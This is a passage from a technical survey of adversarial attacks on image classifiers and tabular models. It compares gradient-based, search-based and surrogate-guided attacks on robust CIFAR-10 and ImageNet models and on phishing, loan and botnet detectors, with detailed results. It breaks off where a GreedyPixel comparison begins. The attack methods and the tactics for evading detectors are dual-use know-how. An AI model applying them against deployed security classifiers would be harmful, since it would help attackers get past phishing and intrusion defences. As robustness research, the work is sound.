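GRS's unexplained advantage over Sparse-RS on sTRADES comes from 101 images that only GRS broke, compared with 33 that only Sparse-RS broke. A difference in code can't explain this, because Sparse-RS's way of proposing changes did no better inside GRS's code. Choosing positions blindly or colours at random made the attack weaker, so the gradient must have helped somehow. The measurements of single moves stopped at step 1,000 of 10,000, and the gradient may become more useful later. It could also produce fewer but better moves.

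### Pixels that have to be next to each other

The same model can have misleading gradients for scattered pixels and useful ones for a patch. When *Sparse-PGD* attacked sTRADES by changing 20 scattered pixels, the better sPGD variant left 81.7% of images correctly classified and Sparse-RS 61.8%. When the attacks could instead recolour one 5 × 5 patch, sPGD left 26.7% and Sparse-RS 56.4%.

Using a patch changes the balance between choosing where to alter the image and choosing the colours. A 5 × 5 square fits into a CIFAR-10 image in only 784 positions, but it has 75 colour values to set. Small gradient steps suit these values because they are continuous, and there are too many of them for blind search to set efficiently.

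Croce and colleagues tested LOAP, a hybrid attack designed for patches. It takes a gradient step on the patch's colours, then tries shifting the patch five pixels in each of four directions and keeps a shift only if the loss improves. With a 20 × 20 patch on ImageNet images, LOAP fooled two networks on 98.3% and 82.2% of images, compared with 87.8% and 79.5% for their best random search for patches. LOAP was stronger without using more compute, since its 1,000 iterations take roughly 7,000 units of compute and the search takes up to 10,000.

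### Is the gradient worth its price?

GRS and sPGD use the same compute per step, so the comparison between them is fair. GRS left fewer images correctly classified than the better sPGD variant in 17 of the 18 main settings, which is good evidence for adding a search to a gradient attack.

The evidence for adding gradients to a search is weaker. GRS was at least as strong as Sparse-RS in every main setting, but both ran for 10,000 steps, and GRS used three times as many units of compute. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not include the obvious check, a run of Sparse-RS with 30,000 queries, even in its appendix. Its equal-compute test includes only the ensemble, and its plots show progress by step rather than by compute.

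More queries would probably help Sparse-RS. *Sparse-PGD* notes that the attack was still improving at 10,000 iterations but doesn't test a larger budget. The early version of GRS gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Extending its runs from 10,000 to 23,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by less than one point on nine of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings and by 2.7 points at most. Sparse-RS searches more slowly, so it might gain more. Extra queries could easily close its 0.4-point gap to GRS on sAT, but they seem unlikely to close the gaps of more than five points on five of the main settings, including 13.9 points on the ImageNet XCiT.

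Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) came closer to an equal comparison in *σ-zero*. They limited the number of colour values an attack may change, so recolouring one pixel can use up three changes. Their gradient attack, also called σ-zero, replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a usable slope. They gave gradient attacks 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries, so each had 2,000 passes through the model. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the gradient attacks still had 50% more compute.

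On one robust ImageNet model with 100 changed values, Sparse-RS succeeded on 69.1% of images, the better sPGD variant on 85.4% and σ-zero on 97.7%. On a robust CIFAR-10 model with 24 changed values, Sparse-RS succeeded on 72.5%, the better sPGD variant on 66.4% and σ-zero on 77.1%. So gradients helped a lot on the larger images, but on the smaller ones only σ-zero beat the gradient-free Sparse-RS. An earlier version of the paper, *σ-zero* (2024), raised the limits to 5,000 steps and 10,000 queries and reported that σ-zero still beat the other attacks or complemented them.

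These results can't replace the missing test of GRS, because σ-zero is a different attack and is much weaker when the limit is on the number of changed pixels. With 20 changed pixels, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images correctly classified on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, while GRS left 3% to 12%.

A small change to GRS could remove most of its extra compute. The published algorithm computes a gradient even for the candidates it rejects, and skipping those gradients would leave the attack's moves exactly the same, given the same random draws. Before step 1,000, GRS accepted an estimated 2% of single swaps on the robust CIFAR-10 models and at most about 20% on ImageNet. With one query per candidate and three more units for each accepted one, an average step would take about 1.06 units on CIFAR-10 and at most 1.6 on ImageNet, so 10,000 steps would take roughly 10,600 to 16,000 units instead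 of 30,000. The existing comparison with Sparse-RS would then be close to equal compute on CIFAR-10, where GRS left fewer images correctly classified in 12 of the 13 settings and tied in the other.

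## When does it pay to run a gradient attack first and a search second?

AutoAttack and Sparse-AutoAttack run each attack only on the inputs that the earlier attacks failed to break. The order of the attacks can change how long the sequence takes but, apart from random variation, not which inputs it breaks. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested a fast gradient attack followed by a slow search on tabular data (rows of named values, such as a loan applicant's income and debts).

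### Inputs that have to obey rules

Each named value in a row is a feature. Any change to the pixels of an image gives another image, but a change to the features of a row can give a row that couldn't exist. Some features are outside the attacker's control, others accept only whole numbers or fixed categories, and many depend on one another. One rule in Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, is that a borrower's open accounts can't outnumber their total accounts. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give a harder example, the formula for a loan's instalment:

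I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

Here L is the loan amount, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332. An attack that lowers the loan to $9,000 must also lower the instalment to $299, or a simple check will expose the change.

The 2021 paper turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds, so that an attack can measure how badly a row breaks the rule.

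| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| a equals b | the size of the difference between a and b |
| two rules must both hold | the sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules must hold | the smaller of their penalties |

A row with 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2, before any rescaling of the features.

### CAPGD, the gradient attack

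CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) climbs the loss minus the sum of all the penalties:

ℓ(x) − Σᵢ penaltyᵢ(x)

At each step, the gradient attack follows the gradient of this objective, projects the row back within the permitted distance of the original, and adds a quarter of its previous move as momentum. It then repairs the row by recalculating every feature that a rule defines by a formula, such as the instalment.

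CAPGD adapts its step size as APGD does. The step size starts at twice the permitted distance. At set points in the run, CAPGD halves it if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the objective or if the best value has stopped improving. CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random row nearby.

CPGD, an older attack, uses the same penalties as CAPGD but shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule and starts only from the original input. On one phishing detector, CPGD left 91.9% of inputs correctly classified, CAPGD left 10.9%, and CAPGD without the adaptive step size left 34.6%. Repairing inputs after every step mattered only on the loan data, where omitting the repair raised one model's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%.

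### MOEVA, the search, and CAA, the sequence

MOEVA is an evolutionary search. It starts from copies of the original row, because that row already satisfies every rule, and mutates only the features the attacker controls. It scores every candidate on the model's probability for the correct class, the distance from the original and the total penalty.

The search gives priority to candidates that no other candidate dominates, rather than adding the three scores together. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. A row that fools the model but breaks a rule can therefore survive alongside a row that satisfies every rule but doesn't yet fool the model, and their offspring may both fool the model and satisfy every rule.

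With the published settings, MOEVA evaluates 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, or 10,000 queries per input. CAPGD takes 10 steps from each of its two starting points, which uses about as much compute as 60 forward passes.

CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD on every input that the model classifies correctly. It then checks whether each result fools the model, obeys all the rules and stays within the permitted distance. Only the inputs that fail this check go to MOEVA, which starts again from the original row and doesn't use CAPGD's attempt. The 2023 version of CAA also ran CPGD, but the later version dropped it because CAPGD broke every input that CPGD broke.

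### What the sequence gained

Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Rules linking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | detect phishing addresses | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | predict which loans will go unpaid | 28 | 10 |
| WIDS | predict survival in intensive care | 186 | 30 |
| CTU | detect botnet traffic | 756 | 360 |

They trained five neural-network architectures for tabular data on each dataset, which gives 20 settings. They attacked only examples from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, and running time for six of the settings.

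| Dataset and model | Unchanged | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAPGD (s) | MOEVA (s) | CAA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 1 | 75 | 17 |
| URL, STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 2 | 90 | 73 |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 5 | 124 | 83 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 5 | 77 | 25 |
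| WIDS, STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 3 | 64 | 59 |

CAPGD beat MOEVA in 10 of the 20 settings, lost in eight and tied in two. Over all the settings and five runs of each attack, CAPGD broke 477 inputs that MOEVA did not, and MOEVA broke 953 that CAPGD did not. These counts exclude inputs that were also broken by BF\*, a slower search that Simonetto and colleagues considered as a third stage. BF\* would have added only five inputs, and on one WIDS model it took 10,472 seconds, compared with 25 for CAA.

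CAA counts an input as broken if either part succeeds, so robust accuracy under CAA could hardly be higher than under CAPGD or MOEVA alone. CAA was less certain to save time, but it was faster than MOEVA in all 15 settings outside CTU, by up to five times.

The paper's abstract reports that CAA beats all existing attacks in 17 of the 20 settings, while the main text reports that it achieves the best result in all but one. The exception is STG on LCLD, where BF\* left 53.0% of inputs correctly classified and CAA left 53.6%. The counts differ because of ties on CTU. No attack succeeded on two of the CTU models, and excluding those as well gives 17. On the other three CTU models, CAA only matched MOEVA, so it was strictly better than every other attack in 14 settings.

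### The break-even rule

Suppose the gradient attack takes time g per input, the search takes time s, and the gradient attack breaks a share p of the inputs. Searching every input takes s on average. Running gradients first takes g for every input, plus s for the share 1 − p that survives. The sequence is faster if

g + (1 − p) · s < s

which simplifies to

p > g / s

So running gradients first saves time when their success rate exceeds the ratio of gradient cost to search cost. On URL with TabTransformer, that ratio is 1/75, or 1.3%. CAPGD reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 10.9%, so it broke 88% of the inputs it attacked. The sequence should have taken

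1 + (10.9 / 93.6) × 75 ≈ 10 seconds

It actually took 17. The formula assumes that MOEVA's running time is proportional to the number of inputs, but the result for RLN on LCLD suggests otherwise. In that test, CAPGD left MOEVA only about three inputs in every thousand, so CAA should have taken little more than one second, but it took 10. About nine seconds therefore seem to be spent on work that doesn't shrink with the number of inputs, such as starting up the search. Small batches may also leave some of the 32 processor cores idle.

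If nine of MOEVA's 75 seconds on URL are fixed in this way, the prediction becomes 1 + 9 + 0.116 × 66, or about 18 seconds, which is close to the measured time. But fixed time doesn't explain every case. The simple formula predicts 53 seconds for TabTransformer on LCLD, where CAA took 83. It underestimated the time in all 15 settings outside CTU, though running the gradient attack first still saved time in every one.

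Running the gradient attack first also saves time because MOEVA always runs all 100 generations, even if it finds an adversarial example in the first few. In the 2021 tests, MOEVA reached a success rate of 84% on a loan model after 12 generations. A search that stopped at its first success would spend little time on easy inputs, which are often the ones the gradient attack would have broken. For such a search, s in the rule has to be the average search time on the inputs that the gradient attack breaks. If that were 12% of the full search time on URL, the break-even success rate would rise from 1.3% to 11%, still far below CAPGD's 88%.

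The same reasoning gives the best order for any two attacks. If the search breaks a share q of the inputs, running it first takes s + (1 − q) · g. Gradients should go first if

p / g > q / s

The attack with more successes per second should go first, even if the other breaks more inputs overall. On the URL dataset with a TabNet model, the search attack MOEVA was slightly stronger than the gradient attack CAPGD, but it took 165 seconds while CAPGD took 8.

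### When gradients break nothing

On the CTU botnet data, CAPGD found no successful adversarial examples against any of the five models. The last column shows CAA's robust accuracy when MOEVA ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100.

| Model | Unchanged | CAPGD | MOEVA and CAA | MOEVA (s) | CAA (s) | CAA, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 98 | 110 | 95.1 |
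| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 98 | 112 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 107 | 116 | 0.2 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 105 | 119 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 157 | 182 | 0.0 |

Increasing the number of CAPGD steps from 5 to 100 changed none of CAA's results. A longer search broke RLN and VIME almost completely, but it barely affected TabTransformer and had no effect on STG. Testing RLN with only the standard settings would have given a robust accuracy of 94.0%, which the longer search reduced to zero.

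With p = 0, the rule predicts that running gradients first can only add time, and CAA took 8% to 16% longer than MOEVA alone. The extra time was more than the 4 to 9 seconds CAPGD takes, so the sequence must have added other work, perhaps checking the results against the rules. It was still small compared with the time saved elsewhere, so an attacker who doesn't know whether gradients will work risks little by trying them.

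The 2021 paper suggests that conflicting slopes caused the failure. On its CTU network, plain PGD fooled the model on every input, but none of the results satisfied the rules. The penalties added 360 terms to the attack's objective, many with slopes pointing in different or opposite directions. Suppose a total must equal the sum of two parts, and the model's loss rises when the total falls and the parts grow. The penalty then pushes the total up and the parts down, which opposes the changes that would fool the model. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolates the effect.

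Correcting the rows afterwards didn't help either. Simonetto and colleagues passed PGD's results to a constraint solver, which looks for a nearby row that obeys all the rules. The solver found one for every CTU input, but the model classified all the corrected rows correctly.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) had more success with this order on three other datasets. Its gradient step is designed to break fewer rules, and its solver is changed to try to preserve the misclassification. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, also considers such combinations promising. But CaFA learns its rules from data, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) judged it unsuitable for data with too many rules. It may therefore not solve the problem on CTU.

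On some data, neither part of CAA achieves much. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's *TabularBench* (2024) used CAA to attack five malware detectors with 24,222 features, and none lost more than two percentage points of accuracy. The benchmark describes these detectors as completely robust, but the CTU results give reason to doubt that, since MOEVA's standard 10,000 queries were too few for some models with only 756 features.

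### Models that learn from rows in their context

Djilani and colleagues applied CAPGD and CAA to two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are transformers trained on synthetic tables. For a new task, they take up to 10,000 labelled rows as context and classify other rows without further training. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and model | Unchanged | CAPGD | CAA |
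|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| LCLD, TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| URL, TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| URL, TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| WIDS, TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| WIDS, TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

Testing TabICL on URL with gradients alone would have made it look four times as robust as it was, but CAPGD still broke 14% of the inputs it attacked. On the older URL models, CAPGD took 1% to 5% as long as MOEVA, so if the ratio is similar for TabICL, running CAPGD first would still save time. As on CTU, extra gradient steps made little difference. Raising MOEVA's generations from 50 to 200 more than halved both models' robust accuracy on URL. The same increase had no meaningful effect on LCLD.

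A defence can make the gradient attack succeed too rarely to be worth running first. Djilani and colleagues replaced rows in the context with adversarial versions made by CAPGD. With this defence, CAPGD lowered accuracy on URL only from 96.4% to 95.8% for TabICL and from 95.6% to 94.7% for TabPFNv2. It broke less than 1% of the inputs it attacked, so running it first would waste time at the same ratios of running time. CAA still reduced the two models' accuracy to 31.0% and 25.9%, so almost all of the drop came from the search.

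### Tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an address has more than 60 characters, and gives the same output for every row that ends at the same leaf. A random forest averages many trees, and XGBoost adds up the outputs of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, so the combined output is still constant within each region between thresholds. *Soft Learning* (2026) states formally that the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so FGSM (a single gradient-sign step) and PGD have no direction to follow. This gradient masking results from the type of model.

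Estimating the slopes from queries doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tree's output jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 when a feature passes 0.50, and the feature is now at 0.47. Raising it by 0.01 doesn't change the output, so the estimated slope is zero. Raising it by 0.05 crosses the threshold and gives an estimated slope of 14, but the attacker has found the jump by trying a larger change, as a search would.

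In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) measured the effect on one phishing dataset and three network-traffic datasets. They compared ZOO, which estimates slopes one feature at a time, with Square Attack. Their robustness index is the average accuracy as the limit on each feature's change rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

| Dataset | XGBoost, ZOO | XGBoost, Square Attack | Forest, ZOO | Forest, Square Attack |
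|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.492 |

XGBoost's accuracy on unchanged phishing data was 0.981, so ZOO had almost no effect, even though it had the larger query budget. By the published settings, ZOO made 980 queries per phishing input at each limit, while Square Attack made 150. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 didn't change XGBoost's index on the phishing data. On UNSW-NB15, measuring the slopes of more features helped ZOO, but it remained far weaker than Square Attack.

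ZOO worked better on random forests. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to averaging, which makes the output smoother. Tree depth may also have contributed. On the phishing data and UNSW-NB15, the maximum tree depth was 12 for the forest and only six for XGBoost, so the forest could divide the data into much smaller regions, with more thresholds close to any given input.

None of these attacks enforced rules between features, so some of the adversarial examples may describe traffic that no network could produce. Djilani and colleagues enforced such rules when they attacked tree ensembles. CAPGD can't run on these models, so they used only MOEVA, which reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 97.4% to 16.3% on URL and from 67.9% to 10.3% on LCLD.

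## Can gradients from another model save queries to the target?

An attacker who sees only the target's scores or labels can still compute gradients on a surrogate model without querying the target. This can help because an input that fools one model often fools another that does the same task. The attacker can use the surrogate's gradients to find a starting point for the search on the target or to choose which changes to try.

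### Starting from an image that fools the surrogate

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested surrogates as a source of starting points in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. Their attack runs 100 PGD steps against several surrogates at once and sends the result to the target. If this query fails, the attack continues from the same point with AutoZOOM or NES, which estimate the target's gradient from its scores. The limit on the change is still measured from the original image.

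On ordinary models, the attack had to make the target output its least likely class, which is much harder than causing just any mistake. The table compares attacks that start from the original image with attacks that start from the surrogates' result. The query counts are averages per adversarial example found.

| Target and query method | Success of transfer alone (%) | Success, original start (%) | Success, surrogate start (%) | Queries, original start | Queries, surrogate start |
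|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8 | 91.3 | 98.9 | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST, NES | 62.8 | 77.5 | 89.2 | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6 | 92.9 | 98.2 | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 63.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 18,797 | 14,430 |

The paper reports that the hybrid cuts queries by over 75% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That is true with AutoZOOM, but with NES the saving was about 70%. The paper also contrasts the hybrid's success rate of nearly 100% on ImageNet with the 3.4% that transfer alone achieved. But AutoZOOM and NES were almost as successful there without any surrogate, so what the surrogates added was a saving of 23% to 32% in queries. (The stated limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image can't have applied as written, since every average exceeds it.)

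Queries fall because some images fool the target immediately and the others start closer to success. The CIFAR-10 results with AutoZOOM show roughly how much each effect contributes. On the images that did not transfer, AutoZOOM needed 2,143 queries per success when it started from the original image and 781 when it started from the surrogates' result. If the attack had kept the direct transfers but started every other search from the original image, it would have averaged about 680 queries overall. Direct transfers therefore account for a little over half of the fall from 1,203 to 276 queries, and better starting points account for the rest.

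Because gradient steps on surrogates need no queries to the target, the attacker can keep going after the surrogates are fooled. In their 2023 survey of black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues found that this often helps. The surrogates were usually fooled almost immediately, but with more steps the success rate of one attack on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Against a target trained to resist attacks, however, success peaked after about ten steps while the surrogates' loss kept rising. The attacker therefore can't tell from the surrogates alone when to stop, but one with queries to spare could test a few intermediate points on the target.

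Surrogates can also help an attacker decide which images to attack first. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* ranked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by how quickly PGD fooled the surrogates, and needed about 20 queries to find ten that transferred to a robust target, compared with 101 in random order. For the images that did not transfer, ranking by the target's own loss saved more queries. Finding ten more adversarial examples took 1,248 queries in order of that loss, 3,465 in the surrogates' order and 26,336 in random order.

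### When the surrogate is the wrong kind of model

Surrogates helped much less when the target had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks, and the surrogates had not. On CIFAR-10, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* tested surrogates with and without adversarial training on both kinds of target. The attack on the robust target succeeded if it caused any mistake.

| Surrogates | Target | Direct transfer (%) | Queries saved, AutoZOOM (%) | Queries saved, NES (%) |
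|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary models | ordinary | 63.6 | 77.1 | 68.9 |
| Two robust models | ordinary | 18.4 | 35.7 | 31.2 |
| Three ordinary models | robust | 10.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Two robust models | robust | 40.7 | 20.5 | 32.1 |

This is probably because the two kinds of model rely on different features of an image, so a change that misleads one leaves the other unaffected. Attacking all five surrogates together gave transfer rates of 63.5% on the ordinary target and 9.5% on the robust one, about the same as attacking the three ordinary models alone. Perhaps this is because PGD concentrates on the models that are easiest to fool. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can instead try each set of surrogates on a few images and keep the one that transfers best.

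A poor surrogate seldom did much harm. The worst case was AutoZOOM on the robust CIFAR-10 model, where the original image was the better starting point for 269 of the 1,000 images. On ordinary MNIST models, this happened for at most 28 images.

The attacker can also retrain the surrogates on the outputs the target has already returned. On the ordinary MNIST model, this raised the transfer rate from 60.6% to about 75% and lowered AutoZOOM's average from 282 queries to 194. But on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, retraining on AutoZOOM's queries lowered the transfer rate from 65.6% to 19.7% and raised the average from 276 queries to 459. Retraining on NES's queries lowered the transfer rate from 65.6% to 40.7% and raised the average from 340 queries to 427. The researchers had no clear explanation, but suspected that the images an attack generates are too similar to one another to train a good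 CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Why a nearly perpendicular gradient can still help

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* also considered steering the search with the surrogates' gradients, but dropped the idea because these gradients were almost at right angles to the target's. This was too pessimistic, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is also almost at right angles to the target's gradient. To be useful, a surrogate's gradient only has to be better aligned with the target's than a random direction is.

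Let g be the target's true gradient and p the surrogate's, both scaled to length 1, and let α be the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker also draws q − 1 random directions, u₁ to u_q₋₁, at right angles to p and to one another, and wants the combination of p and these random directions that points most nearly along g.

We can split g into a part g_S, which is a combination of the q directions, and a remainder at right angles to all of them. For any combination v of length 1, the remainder contributes nothing to the inner product, so

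⟨v, g⟩ = ⟨v, g_S⟩ ≤ ‖g_S‖

The two sides are equal only when v points along g_S. The best combination is therefore the projection of the true gradient onto the space that the q directions span, which Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, state as a proposition. Because the directions are perpendicular, the projection is

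g_S = ⟨g, p⟩ p + Σᵢ ⟨g, uᵢ⟩ uᵢ

Each inner product is, up to a common scale, the slope of the loss along one direction. An attacker who sees scores can measure each slope with one query, plus one query at the current image that is reused for every direction. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance how good the surrogate is, because p gets almost no weight if the loss barely changes along it, and the estimate uses the opposite direction if the loss falls along p.

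The random directions share what p leaves over, so the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

α² + (1 − α²) · (q − 1)/(d − 1)

where d is the number of input variables. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. With q = 50 and a surrogate whose cosine is only 0.1, this gives

0.01 + 0.99 × 49/3,071 ≈ 0.026

The q/d formula gives 0.016 for 50 random directions alone. Reaching 0.026 without the surrogate would take 79 random directions, so one query along the surrogate's gradient is worth about 30 random ones. If the surrogate's gradient had a cosine of zero, the attacker would lose only one direction in 50.

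The surrogate's advantage grows with image size. With 270,000 variables, a surrogate gradient with the same cosine of 0.1 is as useful as about 2,700 random directions. It is more useful than a single random direction once its cosine exceeds about 0.002.

### Choosing how far to trust the surrogate

P-RGF, the 2019 method of Cheng and colleagues, introduced this use of surrogates to black-box attacks on models that return scores. It doesn't measure the slope along p separately and project. Instead, it tilts every random direction towards the surrogate's gradient:

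u = √λ · p + √(1 − λ) · ξ

Here ξ is a random direction at right angles to p, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the tilt. The paper derives the best λ from the cosine α, the number of queries and the number of variables. To estimate α, the attack measures the slope along p and divides it by an estimate of the gradient's length, which it computes from ten random directions and updates only every ten steps.

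If α is large enough, the best λ is 1, so P-RGF follows the surrogate's gradient and skips the 50 queries it would otherwise use for that step. By the formula, this threshold is a cosine of only 0.019 for an ImageNet input with 270,000 variables.

Between the extremes, tilting is less efficient than projecting, because each query measures a mixture of the surrogate's direction and a random one. In the CIFAR-10 example, the paper's error formula gives tilting the equivalent of a squared cosine of about 0.019, compared with 0.026 for projecting.

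Cheng and colleagues attacked three ImageNet models using ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Target | No surrogate | Fixed λ = 0.05 | Calculated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 1,021 | 745 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 624 | 331 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 511 | 265 |

The three success rates on each target were within half a percentage point of one another, so the averages are comparable. Calculating λ saved more queries than adding the surrogate with a fixed λ. The surrogate helped most on ResNet-50, the target most closely related to it, where queries fell by 61%, compared with 43% on Inception-v3.

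A fixed λ works less well partly because the surrogate's gradient matches the target's less closely as the attack proceeds. The average cosine between the two gradients fell over the run, and the calculated λ fell with it.

Knowledge about images can partly replace a surrogate. When the attack tried only coarse random patterns on a 50 × 50 grid of blocks, it needed an average of 372 queries on VGG-16 without a surrogate, not many more than P-RGF's 331. Combining the coarse patterns with a surrogate lowered the average to 250.

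The gain from using a surrogate varied widely across defended models. It raised the success rate from 19.5% to 60.4% against a defence that randomly transforms each image before classifying it, but only from 50.3% to 51.4% against one that first removes noise from the image.

### When the target returns only a label

Small changes to an image usually leave its label the same, so an attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes directly. Ray-search attacks replace the loss with the distance from the original image, along a chosen direction, to the point where the label changes. They then adjust the direction to shorten that distance. The distance changes smoothly with the direction, so it has a gradient, but each measurement takes a binary search of several queries.

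Sign-OPT, an earlier ray-search attack, avoids most of these binary searches. It tilts the direction slightly and queries the label at the old distance. If the image is still classified correctly, the decision boundary is farther away in the new direction; otherwise, it is closer. One query gives the sign of a slope but not its size. Ma and colleagues show that this lowers the expected squared cosine to about 2/π, or 64%, of what full measurements would give.

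To add a surrogate, the attacker needs the gradient of the distance to the surrogate's decision boundary along the search direction. The binary search that finds this distance can't be differentiated, but the attacker can get the gradient from the surrogate's margin, which is zero at the boundary. If tilting the direction raises the margin, the attacker has to go further along the ray to bring it back to zero. The gradient of the distance is therefore proportional to the gradient of the margin at the boundary, which can be computed with one backward pass through the surrogate.

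Ma and colleagues use this gradient in two attacks. Prior-Sign-OPT measures only signs, so it gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as each random direction. Prior-OPT first combines the random directions into one by their signs. It then uses a few more queries for binary searches that measure the slopes along the combined direction and the surrogate's direction, and weights the two accordingly.

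The next table applies the published formulas to the earlier example, with 3,072 variables and 50 directions. It shows the expected squared cosine with the true gradient.

| Method | Target returns | Surrogate cosine 0 | Surrogate cosine 0.1 | Surrogate cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions only | scores | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Projection with surrogate | scores | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.262 |
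| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | label | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | label | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Prior-OPT | label | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.258 |

Prior-OPT makes better use of a good surrogate than Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses only signs. When the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the target's, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is ten times as large for Prior-OPT, because it gives the surrogate's direction most of the weight.

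The attacks searched for the smallest successful change to each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the average length of the change when any wrong label counted as a success.

| Target | Queries | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, one surrogate | Prior-OPT, two surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2,000 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Swin Transformer | 2,000 | 53.4 | 39.4 | 18.0 |
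| Swin Transformer | 10,000 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| ViT | 2,000 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| ViT | 10,000 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

When the target was ViT, a transformer, the single surrogate was a ResNet-50, which has a very different architecture. From 5,000 queries on, Prior-OPT did worse with this surrogate than Sign-OPT did with none, probably because the extra binary searches used more queries than the surrogate's direction saved. Prior-OPT did better than Sign-OPT once ConViT, which is closer to ViT in design, was added as a second surrogate.

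The second surrogate did not help Prior-OPT when the attack on ViT had to produce one particular class. After 20,000 queries, the average change was 12.7 with two surrogates, 11.1 with one and 8.3 for Sign-OPT. In such attacks, the surrogate may not assign the desired class to any point along the ray. Prior-OPT then targets whatever other wrong class it finds there, so its gradient may have little to do with the attacker's goal. Prior-Sign-OPT, which can't give the surrogate much weight, reached 7.5 with the same two surrogates.

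Ma and colleagues also combined the two uses of a surrogate by starting Prior-OPT from the result of a PGD attack on the surrogate. On the Inception-v4 network, this reduced the average change after 2,000 queries from 18.1 to 12.2. After 10,000 queries, the average change was 4.5 with the PGD start and 4.0 without it, so the PGD start helped only an attacker with few queries.

### Letting the surrogate choose only the order

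*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the surrogate for much less. It adds up the sizes of the surrogate's three colour gradients at each pixel, then visits the pixels from the highest total to the lowest. At each pixel it uses eight queries to try every way of raising or lowering the three colour values by the full permitted amount, and keeps the best one only if it lowers the target's margin.

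As in GRS, a misleading gradient can therefore only waste queries. The attack visits every pixel once before returning to any, so it eventually reaches the helpful ones. One pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image but about 401,000 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. With a limit of 20,000 queries, the attack can visit only 2,500 of the ImageNet image's 50,176 pixels, so the order in which it visits them matters more than on CIFAR-10.

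The paper compared different sources for the order, with changes of up to 4/255 per colour value and at most 20,000 queries.

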